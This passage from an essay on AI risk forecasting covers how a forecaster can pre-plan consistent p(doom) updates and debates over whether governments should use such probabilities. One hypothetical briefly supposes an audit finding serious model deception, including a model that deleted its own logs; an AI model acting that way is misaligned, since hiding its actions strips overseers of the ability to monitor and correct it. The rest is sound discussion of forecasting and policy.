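Her stated p(doom) is 20%, but the planned estimates in her first draft average 25%. To close the gap, she can change today's estimate, her planned estimates or the chances she gave the results. She decides that she was giving too little credit to good results, so she lowers her planned estimates for those two results. The average is now 22%, and she raises today's estimate to match. She shouldn't take a gap of a point or two very seriously, because the numbers in her table are as noisy as her other answers.

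Suppose the audit finds serious deception and Ana feels that 60% is right, not the 40% she planned. The report may contain something she hadn't imagined, such as a model that deleted its own logs, and then the extra 20 points may be justified. If it contains only what she expected, she may be reacting to how vivid it is, or her 40% may have been too low. In the last case, her estimate before the audit should have been

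0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 17% + 0.2 × 7.5% = 18% + 8.5% + 1.5% = 28%

Without the table, she could easily have convinced herself that she had always expected to react this way.

Someone inspired by Carlsmith's essay tried this in public in October 2023. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* lists expectations for roughly the following year and how the author should react if they turned out wrong. For example, the author was about 70% sure that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt policies tying safety measures to their models' capabilities by the end of 2024. If the companies didn't, the author should make a "medium" update towards worry.

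The post mostly describes the sizes of updates in words, so readers can't check whether they balance. If "medium" means seven points, the estimate must fall by three points when both companies adopt such policies, to offset the 30% chance of bad news (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3). The author expected the policies to look like good news, but didn't say how much they would lower the estimate. People can easily forget to update on good news they expect.

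The author also called the exercise "suspicious", because a written plan might make it harder to change one's beliefs properly later. An event can turn out to matter for reasons nobody foresaw. Carlsmith likewise warns against limiting a needed correction to stay close to an old number, and in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa and Chan advise against trying to produce small updates. If Ana treats her 40% as a limit, she will ignore the deleted logs. If her new estimate differs from 40%, she should explain the difference and then report whatever she now believes.

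### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's p(doom). They start from the principle that a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a probability must therefore be able to justify it to the public, and they think there are only three ways to try.

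- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but nothing similar enough to an AI takeover has ever happened.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. No comparable model exists for AI.
- **Personal judgment.** Without past cases or a theory, they say, estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

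A good track record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone's 1% for AI catastrophe should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

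Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that "5%" is clearer than "unlikely", and that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. In his view, the probability of heads should be 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process with two outcomes labeled heads and tails. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. An author who uses Lewis's format gives part of that information up front, since ten heads in a row should hardly change the estimate for the fair coin but should change the estimate for the biased coin a lot.

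Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using probabilities of AI catastrophe without a justification. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses their essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian epistemology. This mostly misses their point, because even a perfect Bayesian can be unable to give the public a reason to adopt their starting credence.

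Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy. According to a summary of her post, these probabilities show who predicts AI progress accurately and work well alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can show who is accurate about milestones AI may soon reach, but their example of the two forecasters is a strong reason to doubt that a good record on those milestones carries over to predicting extinction.

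A more damaging reply came from a reader, Aryeh Englander, who commented that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks whether the policies should also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

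They have kept to this position. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives no probabilities and recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, here meaning better able to withstand harm. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued against "extraordinary" interventions. One reason they gave, in a passage Stephen Downes quotes, is that these interventions restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms.

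Some policies don't depend on settling the probability of catastrophe. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and others, supports independent audits, transparency from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept these. They would probably still disagree about halting AI development. A government that decides whether to halt it is making some judgment about the risk, even if it never states a probability.

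Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaints are that forecasters disagree and can't justify their estimates. Very little of their argument depends on instability, though they mention that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. They even cite how few participants changed their minds as a sign that the forecasts reflect what people believed when they arrived. In their view, AI risk forecasts do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three kinds of confidence, reliable evidence and a narrow range of opinion, but they don't list the third, responsiveness to new information, as a failure.

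Instability causes a separate problem, which is easier to fix. If an official planned to act only when an adviser's p(doom) was above 40%, and the adviser's answers varied as Christiano's do, the decision would depend on the day of the meeting. The official could ask several times and average the answers. But even if the adviser had said 50% every day for ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the official to explain to the public where that number came from.
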